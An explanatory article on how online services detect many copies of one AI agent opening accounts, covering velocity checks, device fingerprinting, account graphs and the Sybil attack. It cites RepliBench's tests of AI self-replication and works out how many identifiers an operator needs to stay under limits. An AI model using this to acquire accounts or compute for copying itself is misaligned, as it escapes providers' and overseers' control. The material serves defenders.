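# How fraud detection responds to many copies of one AI agent: velocity checks and correlated behavior

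## Why many copies of an agent might help or hurt it

Fraud detection in online services means telling ordinary customers' accounts from accounts opened to steal, spam or resell access. Software does most of this by scoring each new sign-up, counting how often a phone number or an IP address (the network address a request comes from) has appeared recently, and looking for accounts that seem to belong together. Engineers developed these methods to catch people and simple scripts, and AI agents are a different case. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into clicks, keystrokes and requests. Anyone who can run one agent can usually run a thousand by paying for the extra computing.

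Suppose an operator (whoever controls a group of accounts, human or AI) starts 1,000 copies of one agent and tells each to open a paid account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. Renting computers this way is part of RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself and keep running. At a large company, a thousand attempts would hardly stand out by volume alone. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-ups an hour over the year to April 2025.

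### One sign-up, from first request to later review

The provider learns something about a copy before the copy starts filling in the sign-up form. It sees the IP address the request came from, and its web page can read the browser's version, screen size and similar attributes, which together make up a device fingerprint. Google Cloud tells customers whose sign-up failed that its systems analyze network and browser signals, and that a VPN or proxy, which hides the original address, may be the cause. The provider can infer the type of machine and network from these signals, but not who is using them.

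AWS, Amazon's cloud division, then asks for an email address, a postal address and a phone number. It sends a code to the phone and sometimes adds a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Entering the correct code proves that the applicant could receive a message at that number at that moment, but not that the number belongs to them.

Some services also ask for an identity document. AWS ordinarily doesn't, though it may ask customers in India for additional verification. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) rule that would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but the policy database AGORA lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Some AI companies already run identity checks on some of their customers. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*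 requires an original, physical government ID and possibly a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification* excludes photocopies, scans and digital IDs, and an outside firm, Persona, holds the images. These checks give the service a legal name, a date of birth and a face, but they don't establish that the person verified will be the one using the account.

AWS then checks that the card is active by sending the bank an authorization request, usually for one dollar, which it cancels once the bank approves. Google Cloud also asks for a name and billing address that match the card issuer's records, and it may refuse prepaid and virtual cards.

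An account that passes all of these checks can still fail later, when the service can judge its behavior as well as its credentials. AWS takes up to 24 hours to activate some accounts. Google's form *Verify payment information to continue* asks customers whose billing accounts have been temporarily suspended for payment documents. Facebook (2020) described a system for catching new accounts that had slipped past the registration checks but had not yet made enough connections to do damage.

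### Judging an account alone, or against other accounts

Most of the steps above check each account by itself, for example by testing whether the code is right, the card clears or the passport looks genuine. The result for one copy doesn't depend on the other copies, so the number of accounts that get through grows in proportion to the number of copies. If a copy gets past such a check one time in fifty, a thousand copies will get about twenty accounts past it, and ten thousand will get about two hundred.

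A cross-account check compares the new account with others, often using the same information as a check on a single account. OpenAI's phone check does this by limiting each number to three verifications, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Its document check allows each person to verify only one account or organization. Google Cloud will not open a new billing account for a customer who owes money on an old one. If a cloud provider applied OpenAI's two limits to everyone, the thousand copies would need at least 334 phone numbers and documents from a thousand different people.

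Phone numbers, cards, devices and addresses are all identifiers, which a service can count or match across accounts. Matching becomes more effective as copies multiply because there are more pairs of accounts to compare. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, and a shared identifier or habit in any pair is evidence that one operator runs both accounts. Concluding from such evidence that accounts have the same operator is called linking.

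Social networks adopted group comparison because checking accounts individually had worked poorly. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* looks for groups because any one fake account may look legitimate, with a real-sounding name and a believable profile. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) found that fake accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, tended to register in synchronized and abnormal patterns. Its system compares new accounts in pairs and flags the densely connected ones. It flagged around 400,000 accounts in every million new registrations, and WeChat's security team judged more than 96% of those flags correct. That is a strong result for a check that runs at registration, but up to 16,000 legitimate users per million registrations could still be wrongly flagged.

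### Why copies resemble one another

Agent copies are instances of the same model that run at the same time with the same, or nearly the same, software and instructions. Two copies will tend to resolve an ambiguous question on a form the same way because they use the same model. The harness determines whether they enter text all at once or key by key, and how fast. Shared instructions lead them to take steps in the same order, and shared hosting can give them neighboring network addresses and nearly identical machines. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users and found that patterns of typing, scrolling and mouse movement, known as behavioral fingerprints, distinguished the agents from the people and from each other.

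A thousand human fraudsters would behave less alike than a thousand copies of one agent. Even if they shared a script and a boss, they would type at different rhythms, sleep at different hours and make different mistakes without anyone having to plan it.

The best measurements of how alike copies are come from tasks far removed from sign-up forms. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors in small models' rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. By a standard formula, N copies whose errors correlate at r count as N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent estimators, so thirty copies count as 1.10, and so do a thousand. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three different AI models,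 and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a forecasting crowd.

None of this evidence shows how similarly copies fill in a billing address, but one result from the estimation study carries over fairly naturally. After the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated from copy to copy, so the copies scattered at random around a common center. If their behavior on a website has the same structure, the randomness obscures the center when a defender sees only one copy, but it doesn't move the center, and a defender who observes more copies can locate it more precisely.

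It is less clear how much of the resemblance would remain if an operator used several models. In the estimation study, the correlation between single answers was 0.906 within one model and 0.591 between different models, and the study did not detect greater similarity among models of the same family. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a provider or an architecture, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors even across providers.

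Copies of an agent may also act alike in their timing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists, among the known risks of systems built from many agents, that homogeneous agents can respond synchronously to common information. For example, if the cloud provider reworded one question on its form, some people would have trouble with it at different times over the following days. A thousand copies running together might all have trouble with it in the same minute and recover in the same way. Fraud teams call this synchronized behavior when it happens more often than chance would produce.

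### The Sybil attack and the price of another identity

Computer scientists were studying Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, before AI agents could carry them out. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) defined the problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that do not know one another share work. These networks guard against bad participants by asking several computers at once, which fails if one party is secretly posing as all of them.

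Douceur proved that without a logically central, trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present more than one, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet. A computer knows a stranger only through the messages it receives. Two strangers can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. But participants have unequal resources, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can pass as ρ participants. If the tests do not all take place at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass one after another, without limit. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because once an attacker holds as many identities as the rule requires vouchers, those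 identities can admit any number of others.

A cloud provider does have full authority over its own accounts, but it relies on outside authorities to verify identity: the phone company behind the number, the bank behind the card, and the government behind the passport. The theorem implies that the provider's knowledge of which customers are distinct is only as good as those sources, though not that the provider must fail. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification is the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack completely. It adds that Douceur offered no method for ensuring one identity per party, and that in practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person, which may be expensive at scale.

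Douceur's point about simultaneous tests applies to sign-ups because they arrive over months. A phone number that confirmed one account on Monday can confirm another on Tuesday unless the service keeps a record. A cap such as OpenAI's three uses per number relies on such a record, so a number that has reached the cap can't confirm more accounts later.

In practice, services rely on friction, meaning any step that makes opening or using an account more expensive or slower. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, suppliers charged an average of $0.26 for one phone verification in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. For a thousand accounts, that comes to $260, $100 or $4,930. These are list prices, and the verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to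 verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the cost of one account by a thousand can also overstate the total, because accounts can share resources. If a resource such as a phone number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost g × (K + c) with separate resources and K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c with shared ones, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At phone prices from 2013–2014, a thousand accounts would cost about $146 with a separate number for each, and between $34 and $90 with five accounts per number. A defender who assumes one number per account therefore overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. At the higher of the two number prices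 in the study, a limit of three accounts per number removes the saving entirely. The limit doesn't affect customers with a single account, but it does affect people who have honest reasons to keep several.

### Volume or correlation

There are two reasonable expectations about what the thousand copies achieve.

One view is that many copies help an agent get past checks by giving it more attempts. Every check has an error rate, another attempt takes little effort, and the copies do not get tired or discouraged. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of creating an agent identity near zero and treats a waiting period for new members as a weak barrier against a patient adversary. Where entry is easy, agents can greatly outnumber the people behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that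 security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, nearly ninety agents each.

The rival view is that correlation exposes the group. Anything the copies share can link their accounts, so a single confirmed case can expose hundreds that looked fine individually. Maleki and colleagues point out that sharing resources makes identities cheap but can also help a defender cluster them, if the defender can see the shared resource. An operator can avoid these links by buying separate resources for every account, but then loses the saving. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* quotes an Anthropic report that described shared payment methods and coordinated timing in campaigns that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

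Correlated behavior exposes accounts only if they are alike in the respect the defender examines. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied more than 600,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Most blended into the network of friendships like normal users, rather than befriending one another in the tight clusters researchers had expected, so defenses that searched for such clusters would have missed them.

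Both views can also be right about the same event. Incognia's *You're worried about the wrong AI threat* describes one fraudster who used AI-written automation to create 60,000 accounts on a platform in two days, all traced to a single physical location. Incognia sells location checks, so the example suits its business. If the example is accurate, automation let the fraudster create accounts in bulk, but their shared location linked them all.

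### One account, or hundreds at once

How much either effect matters depends on the operator's goal. An operator who needs only one working account can succeed even if 999 of 1,000 copies fail, provided that the failures do not expose the one that got through. To stop this operator, the provider has to catch every copy, either with a very good single-account check or by linking any copy that passes to the ones that failed.

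An operator who needs hundreds of accounts at the same time has a harder problem, because they must all stay open and each one adds to the evidence against the rest. Many kinds of abuse need this many accounts. In remarks reproduced by Social Media Today, LinkedIn said that attackers often need a large number of fake accounts for an attack to be profitable, and that it therefore trains models to find groups of accounts that look or act alike.

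How long an operator needs an account also matters, because an account that has to last a month must survive later reviews that one needed for an afternoon may never face. A provider that holds every new account for 24 hours delays an operator by a day whether the operator needs one account or hundreds, but with hundreds, the provider also has a day to compare the applications with each other.

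## Velocity checks: counting how often an identifier is used

The simplest way to compare accounts is to count how many of them use the same phone number, card or address. A velocity check is triggered when an identifier appears more than a set number of times within a time window. SEON's *Velocity Checks*, a glossary entry from a company that sells fraud-detection software, summarizes the logic as "If A happens within B time, then do C."

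A count doesn't depend on how convincing any single account looks, so velocity checks have become more useful now that language models can write flawless applications. *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a talk by the payment processor Stripe, lists gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names among the signals that generative AI has made obsolete.

### How the count works

Suppose the cloud provider puts a velocity check on its sign-up page. It has five steps:

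1. Choose an identifier, such as the IP address.
2. Choose a window, such as one hour.
3. At each new sign-up, count the sign-ups from the same address within the window, including the new one.
4. Compare the count with a limit, such as ten.
5. If the count is below the limit, allow the sign-up. Otherwise challenge it with a CAPTCHA or another test, delay it, send it to a person for review, or decline it.

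Stripe's *Rules reference* describes the same parts for merchants to build rules from. A condition combines an attribute, an operator and a value, such as "charges on this card in the past hour", "greater than" and "five". The merchant attaches an action to the condition: allow, block, review, or ask the card's bank to authenticate the customer. Stripe leaves the current payment out of its counts, so on the tenth attempt in an hour the count is nine.

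The response to a velocity check can be gradual. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* suggests allowing the first payment attempt from an IP address, then requiring a CAPTCHA for any more over the next several hours. A rule can also add points to a risk score instead of blocking anything. Visa lists velocity as an input to such a score, alongside location, device and the customer's history.

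A fixed window starts and ends at set times, for example on the hour, and the count then returns to zero. This is easy to run but leaves a gap at the boundary. If a check triggers at ten sign-ups an hour, nine at 1:58 and nine more at 2:01 won't trigger it, because they fall into different hours. A sliding window always covers the last sixty minutes, so the first sign-up at 2:01 would be the tenth and would trigger the check. Stripe's hourly counts work this way. The service has to store the time of each event. In an example from Stripe's documentation, a counter holds the timestamps 10, 20 and 30. When a charge arrives at time 50, the counter drops the oldest and holds 20, 30 and 50. Most of the counters in Stripe's *Supported attributes* stop at 25, so a rule that requires one of them to exceed 25 would never trigger.

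Counting distinct values is often more informative than counting events. Ten charges to one card may come from a regular customer, but ten different cards under one email address are hard to explain. Stripe lets merchants count cards per IP address, emails per card and names per card over an hour, a day, a week or the whole period since 2020. *Create risk rules and lists*, from the payment processor Checkout.com, gives the example of an email address used with more than three cards within 24 hours. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* describes rules that can count unique cards per billing postal code and unique customers per card. For sign-ups, the equivalents are accounts per card and accounts per device.

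One of SEON's example rules combines both kinds of count, banning a device for 24 hours after more than 15 failed logins to more than 7 accounts in under 10 minutes. Someone who has forgotten a password might fail 16 times, but probably not across eight accounts.

The service can count only the identifiers it collects. Stripe's comparisons never match when the attribute is missing, so a limit on email addresses does nothing on a checkout page that doesn't ask for one. Some counts also update far too slowly to catch some kinds of abuse. Stripe's count of customers per card can take up to 72 hours to update. Roberts (2026) reports in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking* that fraudsters use agents to exhaust AI companies' free tokens, the units in which these companies meter usage, within minutes.

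### Setting the limit

A low limit catches more abuse and more ordinary customers. To see how much more, suppose legitimate sign-ups from one address average two an hour and arrive independently of one another. The number in any hour then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k sign-ups, given an average of λ, is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 2, the probability of ten or more legitimate sign-ups from one address in an hour is 0.0000465. A provider that watched a million such addresses would therefore get about 46 false positives an hour, or about 1,100 a day.

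The same calculation for other limits shows what the provider gains and loses by moving the number:

| Limit per hour | False positives per million address-hours | Addresses needed for 1,000 sign-ups in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52,653 | 250 |
| 8 | 1,097 | 143 |
| 10 | 46 | 112 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 91 |

Lowering the limit from ten to five makes the operator find a little over twice as many addresses, but it produces more than a thousand times as many false positives. For most services the added false positives outweigh the benefit, which is why a sensible limit can be so far above the average.

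Real sign-ups are not always independent. If a teacher tells thirty pupils to open accounts before the end of the lesson, their sign-ups will come close together, and a provider whose customers do this will see more than 46 false positives per million. SEON recommends starting from what normal users do, and Stripe lets merchants preview a rule against their past payments.

### Addresses that many people share

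A bigger problem is that addresses don't all have the same average. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed of the internet company Cloudflare, points out that rate limits often treat an IP address as a single accountable party, or even as one person. An address in the older and scarcer IPv4 format may now represent hundreds or thousands of people, because internet providers and mobile networks route many customers through each one. Another Cloudflare post gives the example of several residents of one apartment building visiting the same website. Their requests can arrive from one address and look very much like a bot's.

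A limit of ten sign-ups an hour is unfair to people who share a busy address. An address that averages four legitimate sign-ups an hour reaches the limit in 0.8% of hours, about 175 times as often as one that averages two. At an average of ten, it reaches the limit in 54% of hours, and at twenty, in 99.5%, even though nobody using the address has done anything unusual.

The provider could raise the limit for busy addresses. For an address averaging 20 an hour, a limit of 40 brings false positives back to about 53 per million address-hours. But the higher limit also lets an operator behind that address do more before reaching it, and this approach works only if the provider knows which addresses are shared. Stripe's labels help by marking some connections as cellular or corporate. The payment company Adyen continually assesses how unique each identifier is and adjusts the weight of a match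 accordingly, so a widely shared address should count for less than a rare one.

### What a limit costs the operator

If the tenth sign-up triggers the check, nine get through in each window. The number that can pass is therefore

accounts passed = identifiers × (limit − 1) × number of windows

With a limit of ten an hour, the thousand copies need 112 addresses to sign up within one hour, or about 111 hours from a single address. Ten addresses would take a little over eleven hours. The operator can still create a thousand accounts, but needs more addresses or more time. The limit works better when new identifiers are difficult or expensive to get, so a limit on email addresses achieves little. An operator who needs only one account isn't affected, since one sign-up never reaches the limit.

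The formula overestimates how many sign-ups the operator can add from each address, because it ignores the legitimate ones, which use up part of the allowance. With the usual two legitimate sign-ups an hour, the operator can add about seven rather than nine, and needs about 143 addresses.

The estimate of 112 addresses for an hour also holds only if every attempt succeeds. If a copy gets past the provider's other checks one time in fifty, a thousand accounts take about 50,000 attempts. If the provider limited attempts rather than completed accounts, the copies would need 5,556 addresses for an hour. Stripe counts authorized, declined and blocked charges separately, so a merchant can limit failures specifically.

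Longer windows make the operator wait longer and can also produce fewer false positives. For an address that averages two sign-ups an hour, or 48 a day, the same Poisson calculation gives about 15 false positives per million address-days with a limit of 80 a day, and about 1,100 with a limit of ten an hour. The daily limit also lets through only 79 sign-ups a day, compared with 216 under the hourly limit, so an operator using a single address would need nearly 13 days to create the thousand accounts. Random variation evens out over a day, so the limit can be 1.7 times the average instead of five times. A daily limit alone would let 79 sign-ups through in the first minute, but a service can use both limits together.

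Some real cases involve much larger numbers. Stripe's talk describes a single user who created more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company and never made a legitimate payment. Under a limit of ten accounts an hour, creating that many from one address would have taken about a year.

In its talk, Stripe also says that 14% of new accounts at AI companies are suspected of multi-account abuse. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, gives a figure of more than one in six sign-ups. Both figures come from Stripe, which sells a product that blocks such accounts.

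Some companies have responded by asking for an identifier that is harder to replace. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, began requiring a card for free trials after the trials' computing costs approached or exceeded those of some groups of paying customers. It later dropped the trials and kept a much smaller free plan. A Cursor product manager said in the Stripe talk that the company now runs more than 200 fraud rules.

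### Moltbook, a service with no limit

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had no limit on registrations when researchers from the security company Wiz examined it at the end of January 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 owners were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, which the researchers could count because the site had left its database exposed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that one of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he could register a million agents in minutes.

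With a limit of ten registrations an hour per address, Nagli would have needed more than eleven years to register a million agents from one address. The same limit would have barely affected the average owner, who could have registered about 88 agents in roughly nine hours. A lifetime limit per owner works better against that kind of growth. A cap of three, the number of times OpenAI accepts one phone number, would have held 17,000 owners to 51,000 agents, provided that they couldn't register again as new owners.

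Moltbook is limited evidence about AI agents because the platform had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script, and Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. It still shows how far registrations can grow without a velocity check, whether people or agents create the accounts.

### Card testing and enumeration

Payment companies face a similar problem with stolen cards. In card testing, a thief who has bought a list of card numbers finds out which still work by trying a small payment with each one or saving it to an account on a shopping site. Visa (2025) defines enumeration as automated testing of payment details through online transactions to guess the full card number, security code or expiration date. Stripe uses the two terms interchangeably. In both, the attacker makes a very large number of attempts and expects most of them to fail.

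Stripe says that most card-testing attacks cause an obvious jump in declined or blocked payments. It recommends limiting the number of cards per account and the number of new customers per IP address per day, but warns that filtering on one attribute, such as the IP address, usually isn't enough. Merchants can also undo these limits by accident. In Stripe's system, a payment that matches an "allow" rule skips the merchant's "block" and "review" rules, so a merchant that allows everything under $10 exempts the small payments that card testers prefer.

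Simple limits stopped many card-testing attempts in 2022, but not most of them. Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak of a wave that year. It introduced dozens of new rate limiters, which blocked nearly 40 million attempts over the year, or about two days' worth at the peak rate. Radar, Stripe's fraud-detection system, blocked an additional 400 million fraudulent transactions that year.

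Stripe has since had better results from a model that combines many counts and histories. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's head of data and AI, the model uses recent activity for the buyer, card, device and merchant. It raised the share of card testing that Stripe detected from 59% to 97%. The Stack reports a 64% improvement for attacks on large businesses, which appears to be the same result expressed as a relative increase.

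Card networks, which pass payments between the merchant's bank and the customer's, also run velocity checks with the merchant as the identifier. A Visa fact sheet (2025) lists monthly thresholds of 300,000 enumerated transactions per merchant (about 10,000 a day) and an enumerated share of 20% of the merchant's authorization requests.

### Activity below every limit

Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) reports that attackers now spread their tests across merchants worldwide, at a rate low enough for each merchant's velocity checks to miss them. Each merchant keeps its own count, so in the capacity formula each one adds a fresh allowance for the attacker. If a thousand merchants each have a limit of ten attempts an hour, one device can make nine at each, or 9,000 an hour in total, without reaching any of the limits. A network that added the merchants' counts together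 would see all 9,000.

Most of the counts Stripe offers a merchant cover only that merchant's customers, but a few values, such as the time since an email address first appeared, cover all of Stripe. Its newer score for sign-ups also uses data on devices, email addresses and identities seen by other businesses. Stripe may therefore have already seen a copy that is new to the cloud provider.

Visa and Mastercard can pool data more widely because they see payments handled by many processors. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says the company blocked 13% more unique enumeration attacks in the second half of 2025, and losses tied to enumeration fell 16% from a year earlier. A year before, Visa had reported that enumerated transactions rose 22% over six months while the card numbers involved rose 8%, or about 13% more attempts per number.

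Mastercard's *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks* (Baisden, 2026) reports that the company has identified more than 5 million card-testing transactions, on cards issued in 192 countries, since it launched its threat-intelligence service. The service's product page gives more than 7 million. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and a count of detected tests can rise because detection improved or because attacks increased. Visa's fall in losses is better evidence that pooling works, though Visa also credits other defenses.

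Pooling helps only if the attempts share something to count. In enumeration, each guessed card number may appear just once, so the count per card stays at one however many merchants contribute. But guesses aimed at one bank share their first digits, which identify the issuer. Baisden describes monitoring across the network for targeted ranges of card numbers. Counting declines per range can reveal an attack that counting per card misses, but the bank can't decline every card in the range without blocking legitimate customers.

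Hourly or weekly counts also can't connect a card test to fraud that happens much later. Visa analyzed card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and found that 85–93% of the exposed accounts were linked to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa responds by tracking which cards attackers have tested and warning the issuing banks before anyone uses them for fraud.

The cloud provider has the same difficulty with an operator who gives each of the thousand accounts its own address, phone number and card. Every count then stays at one, so a velocity check can't catch this operator whatever the limit or window, though the operator has to pay for a thousand of each to avoid it.

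## Linking accounts through shared devices, networks, phone numbers and cards

Accounts may still have something in common even if the operator uses each device, network, phone number and card for only one account. If the copies all run on identical rented machines, the provider's sign-up page will record the same browser, fonts and screen for each account, and the provider can link the accounts by those details too.

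### What a device fingerprint contains

Each request from a browser carries HTTP headers, lines of text that give the browser's name and version, the operating system and the preferred language. To set up an encrypted connection under the TLS standard, the browser also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which varies between programs. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, notes that an IP address, alone or with very little other information, can be enough to identify a user.

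The page can also run code that queries the browser for its fonts, screen size, time zone and graphics hardware. In canvas fingerprinting, the code draws a hidden image and reads back the pixels, which differ slightly between combinations of graphics card, driver and fonts. The service stores these values with the account as a device fingerprint. Two accounts with the same fingerprint may come from one device, or from two devices of the same type with the same settings.

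How much a match means depends on how rare the fingerprint is, which researchers measure in bits. If a share p of users have a given fingerprint, it carries

bits = −log2(p)

A fingerprint carries one more bit of identifying information each time the share of users who have it halves. If one user in 1,024 has a given fingerprint, it carries 10 bits, and a provider with a million customers would expect about 977 of them to have it. Singling out one customer in a million takes about 20 bits.

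Several weak attributes can add up to a strong fingerprint. Suppose one user in 16 has the same screen size as a copy of the agent (4 bits), one in 64 has the same canvas image (6 bits) and one in 256 has the same list of fonts (8 bits). If the three were independent, one user in 262,144 would match on all of them (18 bits). In practice, more users would match, because people with the same model of computer tend to have the same screen and many of the same fonts.

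### How unique browsers are

Researchers have run four large studies of this question. In the first, in 2010, Peter Eckersley collected 470,161 fingerprints and found that 83.6% were unique, according to the survey *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019). *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) gives his estimate as at least 18.1 bits per browser, with 15.4 from the list of plugins, 13.9 from the fonts and 10 from the header that names the browser. Those three figures add up to 39.3 bits, more than twice the total, because the attributes overlapped. A sample of 470,161 also can't show more than 18.8 bits.

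A 2016 study of 118,934 fingerprints found that canvas images had become highly informative and that simple changes, such as generic headers or no plugins, would make desktop fingerprints 36% less unique. A third and a fourth study followed in 2018 and 2021. The 2018 study found a share of unique fingerprints two to three times lower than the first two had, which the survey takes as a sign that the result depends heavily on how researchers collect their data.

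These numbers are a poor guide to today's browsers. *SoK* concludes that it is unclear whether such results hold for other devices, other populations or ordinary browsing. It also reports that 80% of fingerprints change within ten days, so fingerprint matching is better at linking accounts opened on the same afternoon than accounts opened a month apart.

Fingerprinting is more widespread than automated surveys had found. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) recorded 30 people's browsing for ten weeks across 3,000 popular websites. Automated crawlers missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites these people encountered, partly because crawlers couldn't reach pages that require a login.

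An AI agent's fingerprint seems to depend mainly on the machine it runs on. Wang found that all but one of the agents that ran on a local computer kept a stable fingerprint there, and that the number of fingerprints per agent closely followed the number of computers in the test. Three of the seven agents (Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude) shared fingerprints with one another. A thousand copies on identical machines should therefore look like one device, or at least one type of device, regardless of how they type and scroll.

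Comparing every account with every other also produces accidental matches. If 100,000 people sign up in a day, they make about five billion pairs, and even if every fingerprint carried 18 bits of identifying information, about 19,000 of those pairs would match by chance. The actual number would be higher because some fingerprints are much more common than others. But the accidental matches would come almost entirely in groups of two or three, while the copies would form a single block of a thousand, so the size of the block is much stronger evidence than any one match inside it.

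### The account graph

Providers can combine different identifiers in an account graph, whose nodes are accounts and identifiers. An edge, or line, connects each account to every identifier it has used. Accounts connected by a chain of edges form a group, which the provider can investigate as if one operator ran them all.

Suppose the provider has found three small clusters:

| Cluster | Accounts | What they share |
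|---|---|---|
| A | A1 to A4 | A device fingerprint |
| B | B1 to B3 | A phone number |
| C | C1 to C5 | An IP address |

The clusters are separate until the operator pays for A2, B1 and C4 with the same card. The shared card joins them into one group of twelve accounts, which raises the number of linked pairs from 19 to all 66. A velocity check on the card would have counted only three uses, which many limits would allow.

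If an analyst then confirms that A1 is fraudulent, the other eleven accounts come under suspicion, including C5, which never used the card. The case against C5 is weaker because the chain from A1 runs through a device, a card and an address, and people can share any of these innocently. If each link independently has a 95% chance of joining accounts run by the same operator, the chance that all three do is about 86%. A provider might reasonably close A2 on this evidence but only ask C5's holder to pass another check.

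Friendships are less useful than shared identifiers for linking fake accounts, because an operator can avoid friendships for free but has to pay for a second card. Fake accounts on Renren rarely befriended one another, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the friendships between them formed by accident, without the attacker's knowledge.

### Strangers who share an identifier

One widely shared identifier can make the whole graph useless. Suppose the address in cluster C belongs to a mobile carrier, and 2,000 of the provider's accounts have used it, including the five in the cluster. The group of twelve grows to 2,007 accounts, almost all of them unrelated.

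Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited addresses that carriers share among subscribers three times as often as other addresses, even though bots made up an average of 7% of requests from the shared addresses and 13.1% from the others. This most affects regions that received few addresses in the internet's early years. African networks, for example, tend to have more people behind each shared address than networks elsewhere.

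The remedy is to weight each identifier by its rarity, using the same formula as for fingerprints. If n of a provider's N accounts have used an identifier, sharing it is worth

weight = log2(N / n) bits

With a million accounts, a card that three of them have used provides 18.3 bits, and an address that 2,000 have used provides 9.0. If the provider requires 15 bits for a link, the card still joins A2, B1 and C4, but the carrier's address no longer joins anyone. The group shrinks from 2,007 accounts to eight. The provider stops suspecting 1,995 strangers, but it also loses C1, C2, C3 and C5, which do belong to the operator.

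It can recover some of these by adding weak evidence together. Two accounts that share a carrier address (9 bits) and a fingerprint (10 bits) would have 19 bits of evidence linking them if the address and fingerprint were independent. They probably aren't, since customers of one carrier in one country often have the same few phone models, so the true weight is lower.

Weighting also fails when the provider has too little data. A small provider might have seen only three accounts from a carrier's address and would wrongly treat that address as rare. Giotsas and Fayed tackle this with a classifier that uses Cloudflare's much larger view of web traffic to recognize shared addresses. It separated carriers' addresses, VPNs and proxies, and ordinary single-subscriber addresses with 98% accuracy, relying largely on how varied the activity from each address was. Thousands of unrelated people visit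 many sites with many devices, whereas one busy machine may send as many requests with little variety.

### Tests on real accounts

Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015), in *EvilCohort*, showed how much a graph can improve on a simple count. They looked for accounts that criminals ran through botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control. A criminal has only so many infected machines, so the same machines tend to log into the same accounts. EvilCohort needs only a record of which IP addresses accessed which accounts. It works in three steps:

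1. Connect each account to every address that accessed it that day, and drop accounts with too few addresses.
2. Link any two accounts that share addresses, and weight the link by the number they share.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to find communities of accounts with unusually heavy links among themselves.

The researchers tested this on one day of email from 21.4 million accounts at a large webmail service, which had already identified 170,427 of them as heavy spammers. The result depended strongly on how many addresses an account needed for inclusion:

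| Minimum addresses | Accounts flagged | Known spammers among them | False positives, as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 94,874 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 51,868 | 3% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 16,626 | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 1,247 | 0% |

At a minimum of ten addresses, only 1.7% of the flagged accounts were false positives. If the service had flagged every account with ten or more addresses, 32% would have been wrong, because many honest people check their email from many places, though they rarely share those places with hundreds of other accounts.

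EvilCohort traded coverage for this accuracy, catching only about 10% of the known spammers. Most of them used fewer than ten addresses, and the clustering found 93% of the malicious accounts that had ten or more. The 1.7% figure is also generous, because the researchers counted a whole community as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers. They therefore classified about a third of the flagged accounts based on the other accounts in their community.

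A provider could improve on these results by ignoring small communities, since the wrongly flagged ones averaged nine accounts and the malicious ones at least 370. The researchers suspected that many of the wrongly flagged communities were households or offices whose internet provider kept changing their IP address. Over five months, EvilCohort flagged 1.2 million accounts, with an estimated 1.9% false positives.

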